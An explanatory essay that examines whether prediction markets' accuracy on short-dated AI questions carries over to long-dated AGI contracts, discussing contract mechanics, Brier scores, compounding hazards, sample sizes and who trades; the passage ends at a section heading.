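# Does accuracy on short-term AI questions carry over to long-dated AGI contracts?

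## Short-dated AI markets and long-dated AGI contracts

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as an election result or a central bank's next decision. Contracts on artificial intelligence have become popular. Late in 2025, bets on OpenAI's latest model came to nearly $10 million, according to The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*. Most AI contracts are short-dated, meaning they resolve within about a year, so there is now a record of how accurately their prices predicted outcomes.

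The same sites also list contracts on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but The Information describes it as an AI system as smart as a person. Some of these contracts are long-dated, meaning they resolve several years to decades ahead, and these have no track record. Some people trust the long-dated AGI prices because prices on short-dated questions have a good record. Whether that is a good reason depends partly on how the contracts work and exactly what they pay out on.

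### How a $1 contract works

A standard contract has a YES side, which pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date, and a NO side, which pays $1 if it doesn't. The losing side pays nothing. Someone who buys YES at 60 cents and someone who buys NO at 40 cents together put up the dollar that the winner collects. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026), an account of American election markets, explains that people conventionally read the 60 cents as a 60% chance. The US Congressional Research Service, which HR NEWS cites, says a little more cautiously that people "generally" regard the price in a liquid market as the market's assessment of the odds.

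Reading a contract's price as a probability relies on traders' incentive to buy when they think the price is wrong. To a trader who thinks the event 70% likely, YES is worth 70 cents on average, so buying it at 60 cents gains 10 cents in expectation. A trader who thinks the event 50% likely expects the same gain from buying NO at 40 cents. Purchases of YES push the price up and purchases of NO push it down, until the money on the two sides balances and the price stops moving. This process doesn't guarantee that the price equals the true probability. The price is more like an average of the beliefs of the people who chose to trade, weighted by how much each will stake. The calculation also leaves out fees, risk aversion and the lower value of a dollar received in five years than one received today, though this last omission hardly matters for a contract that settles next month.

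Traders usually cannot buy or sell at the percentage a market displays. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, the displayed chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion was 65.5%, but YES cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3 cents. Buying NO at 37.3 cents amounts to selling YES at 62.7 cents, and 65.5 is the midpoint of 62.7 and 68.3. A trader who believes the chance is 64% expects no profit from buying either side and has no reason to trade, so that belief does not affect the price. The contract had about $68,000 of trading, not far from the size of the AGI contract described below.

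### Real money, play money and no money

Kalshi and Polymarket are the two biggest prediction markets, and both use real money. Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange. Sport accounts for more than 85% of its trading volume, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited by HR NEWS. Polymarket developed around cryptocurrency and settles most of its contracts through an outside system on a blockchain.

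Manifold looks much the same to a user but runs on play money. New users get a free balance of 1,000 units, and any user can write a question and the rule for settling it. Trading can be very thin. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* (2025), a single bet of 500 units, half a new user's free balance, moved the probability from 23% to 15%.

Metaculus collects and scores probability forecasts, with no trading and no money at stake. Each forecaster enters a probability, or a spread of probabilities over dates for a question about timing, and the site combines the entries into one forecast. A rich and confident person can move Kalshi's price by staking more, but on Metaculus that person gets only one entry and ties up no capital by making it.

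### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Judging any of these venues takes a batch of resolved questions. HR NEWS reports that Angie Nixon, a Florida state legislator, won a Democratic primary for the US Senate in August 2026 after Kalshi had, by one analysis, priced her chance at 5%. A 5% event should happen one time in twenty, and this may have been that one time. HR NEWS also describes a better test, in which the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability compared Kalshi's odds on the day before the vote with the results of 645 primaries. In the races the group classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the prices implied. This is one analysis by an advocacy group, and the result depends on which races count as competitive.

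It tests calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is a separate skill, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both. For one question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For many questions, it is the average of those squares. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

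Suppose there are twenty questions, of which ten turn out YES.

- Ana answers 50% to everything. Her calibration is perfect, since half of the events happen, but she can't tell one question from another. Her Brier score is 0.25.
- Ben answers 80% on ten questions, of which eight happen, and 20% on the other ten, of which two happen. He is as well calibrated as Ana and he discriminates. His score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.
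- Carla sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but answers 99% and 1%. She discriminates as well as he does and is badly overconfident, and her score is about 0.20.

Ana's case matters for AI questions because a venue can be well calibrated by staying near the base rate (how often such events usually happen) without knowing much about any particular event. This is less useful for AGI, which has no agreed base rate.

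The other difficulty is that none of these measures is much use for a single question. A contract priced at 44% gets a Brier score of 0.31 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't, but we can't tell from either score whether 44% was a sensible price at the time.

### The AGI contracts on offer

In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI showed a 44% chance of AGI before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where users of a cryptocurrency wallet can trade the contract. Kalshi also has a broader contract on an announcement by any company, and PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists its prices by date. Polymarket's contract covers only OpenAI and runs through the end of 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives its price and rules.

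| Contract | Prices | Pays YES if |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | April 2026: 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the source |
| Kalshi, any company | 28 March 2026: 51% before April 2028, 48% before July 2028, 56% before 2029, 57% before 2030, 62% before 2031 | Any company, public or private, officially announces that it has achieved AGI |
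| Polymarket, OpenAI | June 2026: 12% before 2027 | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created an AGI |
| Manifold, AGI in general | Late 2025: about even between before and after 2036 | AGI arrives (play money) |

Kalshi's OpenAI prices fit a belief that OpenAI is about equally likely to make its announcement in each year from 2027 to 2029, if it has not already done so. This probability, called the annual hazard, is about 13% in 2027, when the cumulative probability rises from 15% to 26% (11 points out of the 85 that remain). It also averages about 13% a year over the following two years, when the cumulative probability rises from 26% to 44%.

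The prices for an announcement by any company are less consistent. An announcement before April 2028 is also an announcement before July 2028, so the July contract cannot be worth less than the April one, yet it was priced three points lower. A trader could buy YES on July for 48 cents and NO on April for 49 cents, and get back at least a dollar for 97 cents whatever happened. Perhaps nobody could trade at the listed prices, and a gap between buying and selling prices like the one on the Anthropic contract would wipe out the profit. The later contracts imply a hazard of about 2% in 2029 and 12% in 2030, and it's hard to think of a reason why announcements would nearly stop for a year and then resume. One would expect small errors like these where few people are checking the prices.

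The known trading volumes are small. By June 2026, Polymarket's contract had drawn $78,000 in volume from 504 traders in 3,371 transactions, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket. That is about $23 a transaction, and the total is less than a hundredth of what traders bet on the OpenAI model in late 2025. Volume also overstates the money at stake, because it counts the same contract each time it changes hands. Open interest, the number of contracts still outstanding, is the better measure. The predecessor contract, on an announcement by the end of 2025, had a higher volume of $358,000, and its last trades priced YES at a tenth of a cent, according to Struct.

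### Contracts on an announcement

Every real-money contract in the table resolves based on what a company says, with no panel testing a system. Many contracts with AGI in the title are therefore ordinary short-dated questions about corporate communication, like "will the company release its model by June?" An extreme case is Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* (2025), which depended only on what OpenAI said on the day it released that model, and resolved NO. A correct price on such a question is much stronger evidence that traders understand how OpenAI communicates than that they understand the path to AGI.

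The exact wording of AGI contracts began to matter in September 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He added that for him personally, "I do think we're there", according to a report by the news site Axios cited in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that Astra had achieved AGI. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports his claim and notes that the stock market barely reacted.

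Whether OpenAI has announced AGI depends on the contract. Manifold's question about 2025 accepted a claim by a top executive, naming Brockman as an example, so the same remark a year earlier would have made a strong case for YES. Kalshi requires an announcement by OpenAI, and an opinion its president holds "personally" is arguably not one. Polymarket accepts an official representative, which Brockman surely is, but the representative must announce that OpenAI has created an AGI. Huang's post was about another company's model, so on a literal reading it does not count even for Kalshi's contract on any company, which requires the company to announce that it has itself achieved AGI. On 7 September, four days after Brockman's remark, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still treated an OpenAI announcement before 2027 as something to bet on, so the remark had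 evidently not settled the question.

Polymarket handles such disputes through an "optimistic oracle" run by a project called UMA. An approved person proposes an outcome and backs it with a deposit. The outcome stands if nobody challenges it, but a challenge can lead to a vote by holders of UMA's token. For the AGI contract, voters would use official information from OpenAI and a consensus of credible reporting. According to ClearMarket, the rules contain no tie-break if these sources disagree. A trader in this contract is therefore betting partly on how the voters would interpret the word "announces".

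The price also depends on what OpenAI would gain from an announcement. Under its earlier agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would have ended once it was judged to have reached AGI. Tech Trenches reports that an amendment of 27 April 2026 removed this condition, so the payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. Such an amendment can alter the chance of an announcement overnight, even if AI systems are no more capable than before. Conversely, NO would win if OpenAI built a system that everyone else called AGI but declined to use the word.

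Little real money is bet on distant AGI dates. Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI runs to the start of 2031, less than five years from the prices in the table, and its OpenAI contract ends a year earlier. Kalshi does list longer contracts on other subjects: a dataset of its markets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, includes one on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099 (or before his death, if that comes first), apparently priced at about 11 cents. AGI forecasts for dates a decade or more away come from Manifold and Metaculus, where forecasters don't risk real money. So "the market's view of AGI" can mean a real-money price on an announcement by about 2030, or a forecast of AGI itself with no real money behind it. None of these sites offers a real-money price on AGI with a decade-long horizon.

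### The argument in outline

On AI questions that resolved within about a year, prices and forecasts were well calibrated and separated likely events from unlikely ones. The same venues produce AGI prices in the same way. By this inference, a 44% price on an AGI deadline years away deserves roughly as much trust as a 44% price on next month's model release.

It's a natural inference, because the usual reason for trusting a price is the way in which trading produces it. The reply is that trading corrects prices only under certain conditions, and that those conditions weaken as the horizon grows. If the reply succeeds, it does not follow that the AGI prices are too high or too low, only that the short-dated record is poor evidence that they are right. The forecaster Nuño Sempere set out a version of this argument in 2023. It has four premises:

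1. Who trades: the people who keep short-dated prices accurate are largely absent from long-dated contracts, and those who remain include more enthusiasts with a stake in one answer.
2. Locked capital: a long-dated position ties up money until it settles or finds a buyer, so that even when a venue pays interest on positions, a price may have to be far wrong before correcting it pays.
3. Inside information: part of the accuracy on short-dated AI questions comes from people who already know what a company is about to do, and nobody has knowledge of that sort about AGI in the 2030s.
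4. Missing feedback: traders on short-dated contracts soon find out whether they were right, and lose money if they were not, while a person who misjudges a long-dated contract may go a decade without either the lesson or the loss.

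## What it would mean for accuracy to transfer

Anyone who trusts a ten-year price because of a one-year record is assuming that accuracy transfers, meaning that it carries over from short horizons to long ones. (The horizon is the time between a forecast or price and the resolution of its question.) But "accuracy transfers" can mean quite different things:

- Calibration: if a venue's one-year probabilities match how often the events happen, so do its ten-year probabilities.
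- Ranking: the people who forecast best at one year also forecast best at ten.
- Direction of bias: if forecasts of AI progress are too low at one year, they are also too low at ten.

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a small venue has two forecasters, Dora and Emil, and publishes the average of their probabilities. Each forecaster gives a single probability to all the questions in a large batch. On one-year questions, 30% of the events happen, and both forecasters are slightly too low. On ten-year questions, 60% happen, and the table shows three ways their forecasts might turn out.

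| | Dora | Emil | Venue's average | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 29% | 26% | 27.5% | 30% |
| Ten years, only calibration transfers | 70% | 54% | 62% | 60% |
| Ten years, only ranking transfers | 75% | 90% | 82.5% | 60% |
| Ten years, only direction of bias transfers | 30% | 45% | 37.5% | 60% |

When only calibration transfers, the venue's average is still within about two points of the truth, though slightly too high, and Emil now beats Dora. When only ranking transfers, Dora still beats Emil, but both are much too high. When only the direction of bias transfers, both are still too low, but Emil beats Dora and the average is off by more than 20 points.

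The distinction matters because people use AGI prices differently. Someone who takes Kalshi's 44% at face value needs calibration to transfer. A ranking of forecasters only helps in choosing whom to listen to, and the best forecaster might still be badly wrong. Knowing the direction of bias helps in adjusting the price. A trader who notices that short-dated forecasts of AI progress tend to be too low might raise 44% to 55%, which would make the estimate worse if the bias reverses between one-year and ten-year forecasts.

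Accuracy on short-range questions might plausibly fail to transfer to long-range ones. Sempere's essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-range questions and possibly a bad one for long-range questions. A forecaster who learned the rule from a few hundred short-range questions might apply it to long-range ones without knowing it.

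Calibration can also transfer without being useful, since a venue can stay calibrated just by sticking to base rates, as Ana does with her 50% answers. A more useful forecaster may be less well calibrated. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. A fifth of the 10% forecasts come true, so this forecaster is less well calibrated but clearly more useful.

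There is some evidence that the ranking of AI forecasters can reverse at longer horizons. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 language models to forecast quantities such as treasury and population in simulated runs of a strategy game. The more capable models, as measured by an index of general benchmarks, made better forecasts at the shortest horizon (rank correlation +0.67) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42). With real measles data from 1928 to 1962, the correlation similarly fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty. The more capable models spotted fast growth sooner but were too confident that it would continue, so their high-end estimates were too high when the growth ended.

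This reversal is limited evidence about AGI contracts. It appeared when Merrill and colleagues scored the whole spread of values a model considered possible. When they used Brier scores on yes-or-no questions from the same games, the more capable models still did better (+0.45). A contract on AGI before 2030 is a yes-or-no question, while a forecast of when AGI will arrive is a spread of possible dates. So in principle, a forecaster could be reliable on the contract but not on the date.

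### A longer horizon and a different question

A long-dated AGI forecast usually differs from the short-dated record in both horizon and subject. The record contains questions like "will the top score on this maths benchmark pass 80% within a year?", where a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. Moving that deadline to 2036 changes only the horizon, while asking whether AGI will exist within a year changes only the subject. Asking whether AGI will exist by 2036 changes both, and accuracy could fail to carry over because of either.

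Forecasting AGI is very different from forecasting a benchmark score. A forecaster can draw a trend line through a benchmark's past scores, and anyone can look up the result. AGI has no earlier instance and no trend line of its own, and people disagree on what it is. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" into a forecasting question.

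*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reports a conversation with a superforecaster, a generalist selected for high accuracy in a forecasting tournament. The superforecaster guessed that it is fairly easy to predict that computing hardware will keep getting cheaper, but very difficult to predict when new technologies will appear. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, a good twenty-year forecast of chip prices would be weak evidence that the forecaster can predict when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo also points out that information about the weather is useful for only days, while information about the climate is useful for decades. How much accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens therefore depends on the subject.

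One way to isolate the effect of the horizon on accuracy is to follow the same question as its deadline approaches. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) did this for geopolitical questions that were open for at least twelve weeks, and found that average accuracy improved steadily towards resolution. Some of the improvement came from new information, and some came from possibilities dropping out, as when teams leave a knockout competition. But the horizon in that study changed by three months, far less than the many years involved in the AGI case.

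Isolating the subject is harder because the big forecasting records contain so few questions about technology. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that Ezra Karger and colleagues built to score AI forecasters, draws its questions from prediction markets and public datasets. In the breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, only 259 of 6,402 questions concern science and technology, while 3,353 concern security and defence. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the resolved questions also skew towards the shortest horizons.

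The two changes aren't fully separate, because a question that is clear today can become unclear over a decade. Even for a seemingly simple measure like computing operations per dollar, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* notes that the figure depends on the numerical precision of the operations and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. A question writer can settle such details more easily for next year's chips than for the chips of 2036.

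### How a yearly probability compounds

Even if the subject stays the same, a small error at one year can become a large error at ten. Suppose that an event has the same annual hazard h every year. The probability that one year passes without the event is 1 − h, and the probability that T years in a row do so is (1 − h)^T. The probability P that the event happens at some point within T years is what remains:

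P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

A hazard of 5% a year gives a ten-year probability of 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, and a hazard of 10% gives 1 − 0.90^10, or 65%. So two people who differ by 5 points about next year differ by 25 points about the next decade. The gap peaks at about 26 points around year thirteen, then shrinks as both people become nearly certain that the event will have happened. Over fifty years, their probabilities are 92% and 99.5%.

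The hazard for AGI presumably varies from year to year, so the calculation needs a different factor for each year: P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T). A consistent forecaster's probabilities would follow this formula, and evidence from 25-year forecasts bears on whether real forecasters' probabilities do.

Compounding also makes it hard to compare scores across horizons. As Paleka and colleagues explain, a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). If the hazard is 10% a year, a forecaster who knows this scores 0.09 on average on one-year questions and 0.23 on ten-year questions. The ten-year score is more than twice as bad, even though the forecaster is equally well informed. Testing whether skill has fallen therefore requires comparing forecasters on the same questions, or comparing each score with the best achievable score.

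### How many questions it takes to tell 5% from 10%

If a one-year record could show whether 5% or 10% is right, compounding would matter less, because the error would be visible before it grew. But distinguishing 5% from 10% takes a lot of questions.

Suppose that the true probability is 10% on every question in a batch. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that if the true probability is p and a forecaster answers q, the expected Brier score is

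p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the event, so it is the same for every forecaster. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for being wrong. For a forecaster who answers 5%, the penalty is 0.05², or 0.0025.

That difference is small compared with the effect of luck on any one question. If the event happens, the 5% forecaster scores 0.9025 and the 10% forecaster scores 0.81, so the 5% forecaster does worse by 0.0925. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.0025 and 0.01, and the 5% forecaster does better by 0.0075. The difference averages 0.0025, but its standard deviation (the typical size of its random variation) is 0.03, twelve times as large.

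Averaging over n independent questions reduces the random variation to 0.03/√n, known as the standard error. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously if it is at least two standard errors. For 0.0025 to equal two standard errors, √n must be 24, so n must be 576. But 0.0025 is only the average difference, so with 576 questions the measured difference would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of measuring a difference of at least two standard errors requires about 1,160 questions.

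Larger errors are much easier to detect. In general, meeting the two-standard-error bar takes n = 16p(1 − p)/(q − p)² questions, so halving the error quadruples the number needed. Telling 10% from 50% takes only nine questions. A good short-dated record can therefore show that the forecasts are not wildly wrong at one year, but it can't easily rule out the small errors that compound into large ones.

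With too few questions, the less accurate forecaster often gets the better score. The 5% forecaster scores better whenever fewer than 7.5% of the events happen. Even though the true rate is 10%, this occurs about 35% of the time with ten questions and about 21% of the time with a hundred. The problem is worse for rarer events. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until the catastrophe happens, which takes fifty years on average, a forecaster who says 2% each year will have a worse record than one who says 0%. If it happens in the fiftieth year, the 2% forecaster takes a narrow lead, with a total Brier score of 0.98 against 1.00.

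Ranking many people is harder still. Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which the contestants' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won. The most accurate all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in a direction that improved their scores. The effect weakens if no contestant is very accurate, and Aldous acknowledges that the model unrealistically treats people's errors as independent. Still, the result suggests caution about following whoever tops a one-year leaderboard.

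### Questions that share a cause

The figure of 576 holds only if the questions are independent, and AI questions from the same year are not. A new training method might raise scores on a dozen benchmarks, bring forward several model releases and encourage company executives to talk about AGI. A shortage of chips might do the opposite. One correct guess, that AI would progress quickly that year, would make a forecaster look good on all of these questions.

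Paleka and colleagues make the same point about politics. The result of the 2024 US presidential election affected many questions about 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. If both results were equally likely, an honest forecaster had to average over them. A forecaster who assumed one result had a 50% chance of an excellent score on the whole batch, and so a better chance of finishing first than the honest forecaster.

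A standard formula shows how much this matters. If every pair of questions has correlation ρ, then n questions carry as much information about the average score as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 576 questions are worth about 19 independent ones. Adding more questions from the same year barely helps, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20. Matching 576 independent questions would take about 29 years of questions, assuming the years are independent of each other. The 0.05 is only an illustration, but for a single year to be enough, with any number of questions, the correlation would have to be below about 0.0017. That seems very unlikely for questions about one fast-moving industry.

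Duplicate questions add to the problem. *ForecastBench* and similar exercises usually average over questions, and *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that an event appearing twice counts for more in each forecaster's score. It suggests that giving each block of related events equal weight might be better. Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI has at least five deadlines, so a single announcement could settle five contracts at once, and counting each contract separately would record five successes.

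*ForecastBench* acknowledges that its statistical tests assume independent questions and may therefore overstate how certain a difference between two forecasters is. It suggests that its wide range of topics and sources reduces this problem. That is reasonable for a benchmark that mixes sport, wars and stock prices, but a set of questions only about AI doesn't have that protection.

### The case for transfer

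There are good reasons to think that some accuracy transfers, and none of this shows otherwise. By the formula above, a forecaster who gets the hazard right for each year of a decade also gets the ten-year probability right. Yearly errors matter little if they point in different directions, because they largely cancel. If the true hazard is always 10% and a forecaster says 5% for five of the years and 15% for the other five, the ten-year probability is 66%, almost the same as the correct 65%. The ten-year probability is far off only when the errors consistently point in the same direction. Forecasting 5% every year gives 40%, and forecasting 15% every year gives 80%.

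The weak point is that the forecaster has to estimate all ten hazards today. The chance of AGI in 2035, given that it has not arrived by the end of 2034, covers only one year, but someone forecasting in 2026 has to estimate it about eight years before that year begins. A record of forecasting each year shortly before it starts shows skill at a different task. Errors in the distant hazards are also likely to point in the same direction, because the estimates all come from the same beliefs about how AI develops.

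The other reason to expect transfer is that forecasting skill seems fairly general. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Before the tournament, it was a serious possibility that success at this sort of forecasting was mostly luck, in which case people who did well on one set of questions would do no better than others on the next.

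Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that early differences in accuracy persisted. They studied 743 forecasters who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. After the first 25 questions had closed, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.54 standard deviations over the rest of the tournament. People also scored consistently across questions, at 0.88 on a scale from 0 (pure luck) to 1. The lasting gap is compatible with Aldous's simulations, because luck matters much less in the average of 100 people than in the choice of a single winner.

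Mellers and colleagues also sorted the questions by format, by region of the world and by how long they stayed open. People who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor explained much of the variation. Kokotajlo reports from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* that individual accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2%, kept their status. He thinks the habits behind these results look like general skills for finding the truth, which should be useful beyond geopolitics and the near term.

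Some of the persistence has other explanations. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project moved its top performers into elite teams each year, so their later success was partly due to better teammates. Mellers and colleagues found the same consistency when they excluded those teams. They also found that accurate forecasters spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often. Frequent updating helps when the score is averaged over every day until a question closes, but it can't improve a forecast for 2036 that people have to act on now. Accuracy was also related to reasoning ability and political knowledge, and reasoning ability at least seems likely to help at any horizon.

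These results are also about ranking. Mellers and colleagues sensibly standardised the scores within each question, because people chose which questions to answer and some were easier than others. But standardising removes any error that everybody shares. If all 743 forecasters had expected too little change by the same amount, their ranking would have been the same and the consistency measure would still have been high. So the Good Judgment Project supports the claim that good forecasters stay good relative to others. It gives much less support to the claim that a well-calibrated venue stays calibrated, or that a shared bias keeps its direction.

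The horizons were short too. The questions that Mellers and colleagues analysed were open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 109, so even their "long" questions lasted little more than a year at most. A ten-year AGI question has a horizon almost nine times as long as the longest of these. Himmelstein and colleagues confirmed that past accuracy predicts future accuracy in a later tournament, but its seasons lasted only six to eight months. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) notes that the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by their rank after seasons of about nine months, and that tournaments whose questions take many years to resolve need other ways to spot skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) at least makes it possible to compare people's short-range accuracy with their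 long-range views.

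## Who trades short-dated and long-dated contracts

The Good Judgment Project followed the same people from one batch of questions to the next. In a prediction market, however, the people betting on next month's model release may not be the people betting on AGI before 2030. Each contract's price depends on the beliefs, wealth and motives of the people who trade it. If two contracts have different traders, an accurate price on one is weak evidence that the other's price is accurate, even when both are on the same site.

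### How beliefs and money set a price

What we can infer about traders' beliefs from a price depends on how they bet. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers traders who care only about expected profit and have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Each trader spends the whole budget on YES if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and on NO otherwise. If YES trades at 44 cents, YES buyers supply 44 cents of every dollar at stake, so 44% of the money comes from people who think the event is more than 44% likely.

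The price doesn't depend on how far above 44% their estimates are. If they are all barely above 44% and everyone else is at zero, the mean belief is about 0.44 × 0.44, or 19%. If they are all certain and everyone else is barely below 44%, the mean is about 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.44, or 69%. In general, a price of p means only that the mean belief is between p² and 2p − p². This range is widest at 50 cents, from 25% to 75%, and narrows as the price approaches zero or a dollar. At 5 cents, the mean belief is below 10%.

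Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that this is the worst case. Few people would stake their whole budget on a disagreement of one percentage point. In their main model, traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that a given percentage gain is worth the same to a rich trader as to a poor one. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

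y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

A negative number of YES contracts means buying NO. At 44 cents, a trader with $100 who thinks the event is 60% likely spends about $29, while Manski's trader would spend the full $100. Purchases are proportional to both the trader's wealth and the gap between their belief and the price, so YES and NO purchases balance exactly when the price equals the wealth-weighted mean belief.

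With other attitudes to risk, the price only approximates the mean belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the gap is typically within about one percentage point when beliefs span ten points. They warn that it can be larger when beliefs are widely spread, when the price is near zero or a dollar, or when something restricts trading. Beliefs about AGI are very widely spread, but the gap may still be tolerable. Suppose half the money belongs to people who think AGI before 2030 is 5% likely and half to people who think it is 90% likely. Their formula for more cautious traders (relative risk aversion of 3, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility) gives a price of about 44 cents, while the mean belief is 47.5%.

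In a postscript, Manski accepts the result for logarithmic utility and adds that in general the price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) makes the different objection that a price can be the best available predictor without being anybody's mean belief. That's true, so Manski's bounds show only that inferring beliefs from a price requires assumptions about the traders, not that AGI prices are inaccurate.

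The bigger problem for AGI contracts is who trades them. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give a good reason to read a price as an average of beliefs, but that average includes only the people who trade. Suppose nine enthusiasts with $100 each think AGI before 2030 is 70% likely, and a professional trader with $10,000 thinks it is 30% likely. If all ten trade, the wealth-weighted mean is 33%. If the professional doesn't trade, it is 70%.

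### A few accounts do most of the trading

A small minority of traders matter most to prices on Polymarket. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes 79.2% of the money in its data to the top 1% of accounts. Trading is also concentrated by subject, with the top 1% of events making up 64% of the volume. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades for *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. According to a newspaper report on the same research, relayed by Slashdot, about 1,200 people made $591 million, more than half of the total.

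Accuracy seems to come from a minority of traders too. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a co-author of a study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts credits an informed minority with the market's accuracy. The study classed 3.14% of users as skilled winners, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

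Large profits don't reliably identify skilled traders, since only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises research by Joshua Della Vedova, which found that the more accurate traders were not the more profitable ones because they tended to buy after the price had moved. Traders who placed their orders early and patiently made the profit. That skill is useful on a contract with news every week, but probably less useful on one that may go months without any.

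There is good evidence that a market dominated by an unrepresentative minority isn't necessarily biased. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, used account-level data from Kalshi's 2024 election contracts. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Users who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and lost 56% of what they traded. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and when weighted by money, the side they took was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

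Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in the national race, with an average Brier score of 0.185 over the last month against 0.241 for the best model. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks because it depends on a single outcome. Donald Trump won, and the markets had given him a higher chance than the models had. The evidence about which way heavy traders bet would be the same whoever had won.

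If the same is true of AI contracts, having many AGI enthusiasts among the traders does little harm as long as enough profit-seeking traders bet against them. The first premise therefore has to be mainly that these profit-seeking traders are missing.

None of these figures shows who trades AGI contracts. Crane and Strumpf cover only elections. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, sort Polymarket's contracts into seven categories. The closest to AI is "Tech", which accounts for 1.1% of the money spent. They calculate returns only for contracts that had resolved by March 2026, which excludes any with years left to run. The claim that skilled traders avoid AGI contracts is therefore inferred from the size of those contracts.

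Someone could check this claim, at least on Polymarket, where trading records are public. They could list the accounts with the best results on short-dated AI contracts and count how many are among the 504 traders in the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027.

### Why professionals skip small contracts

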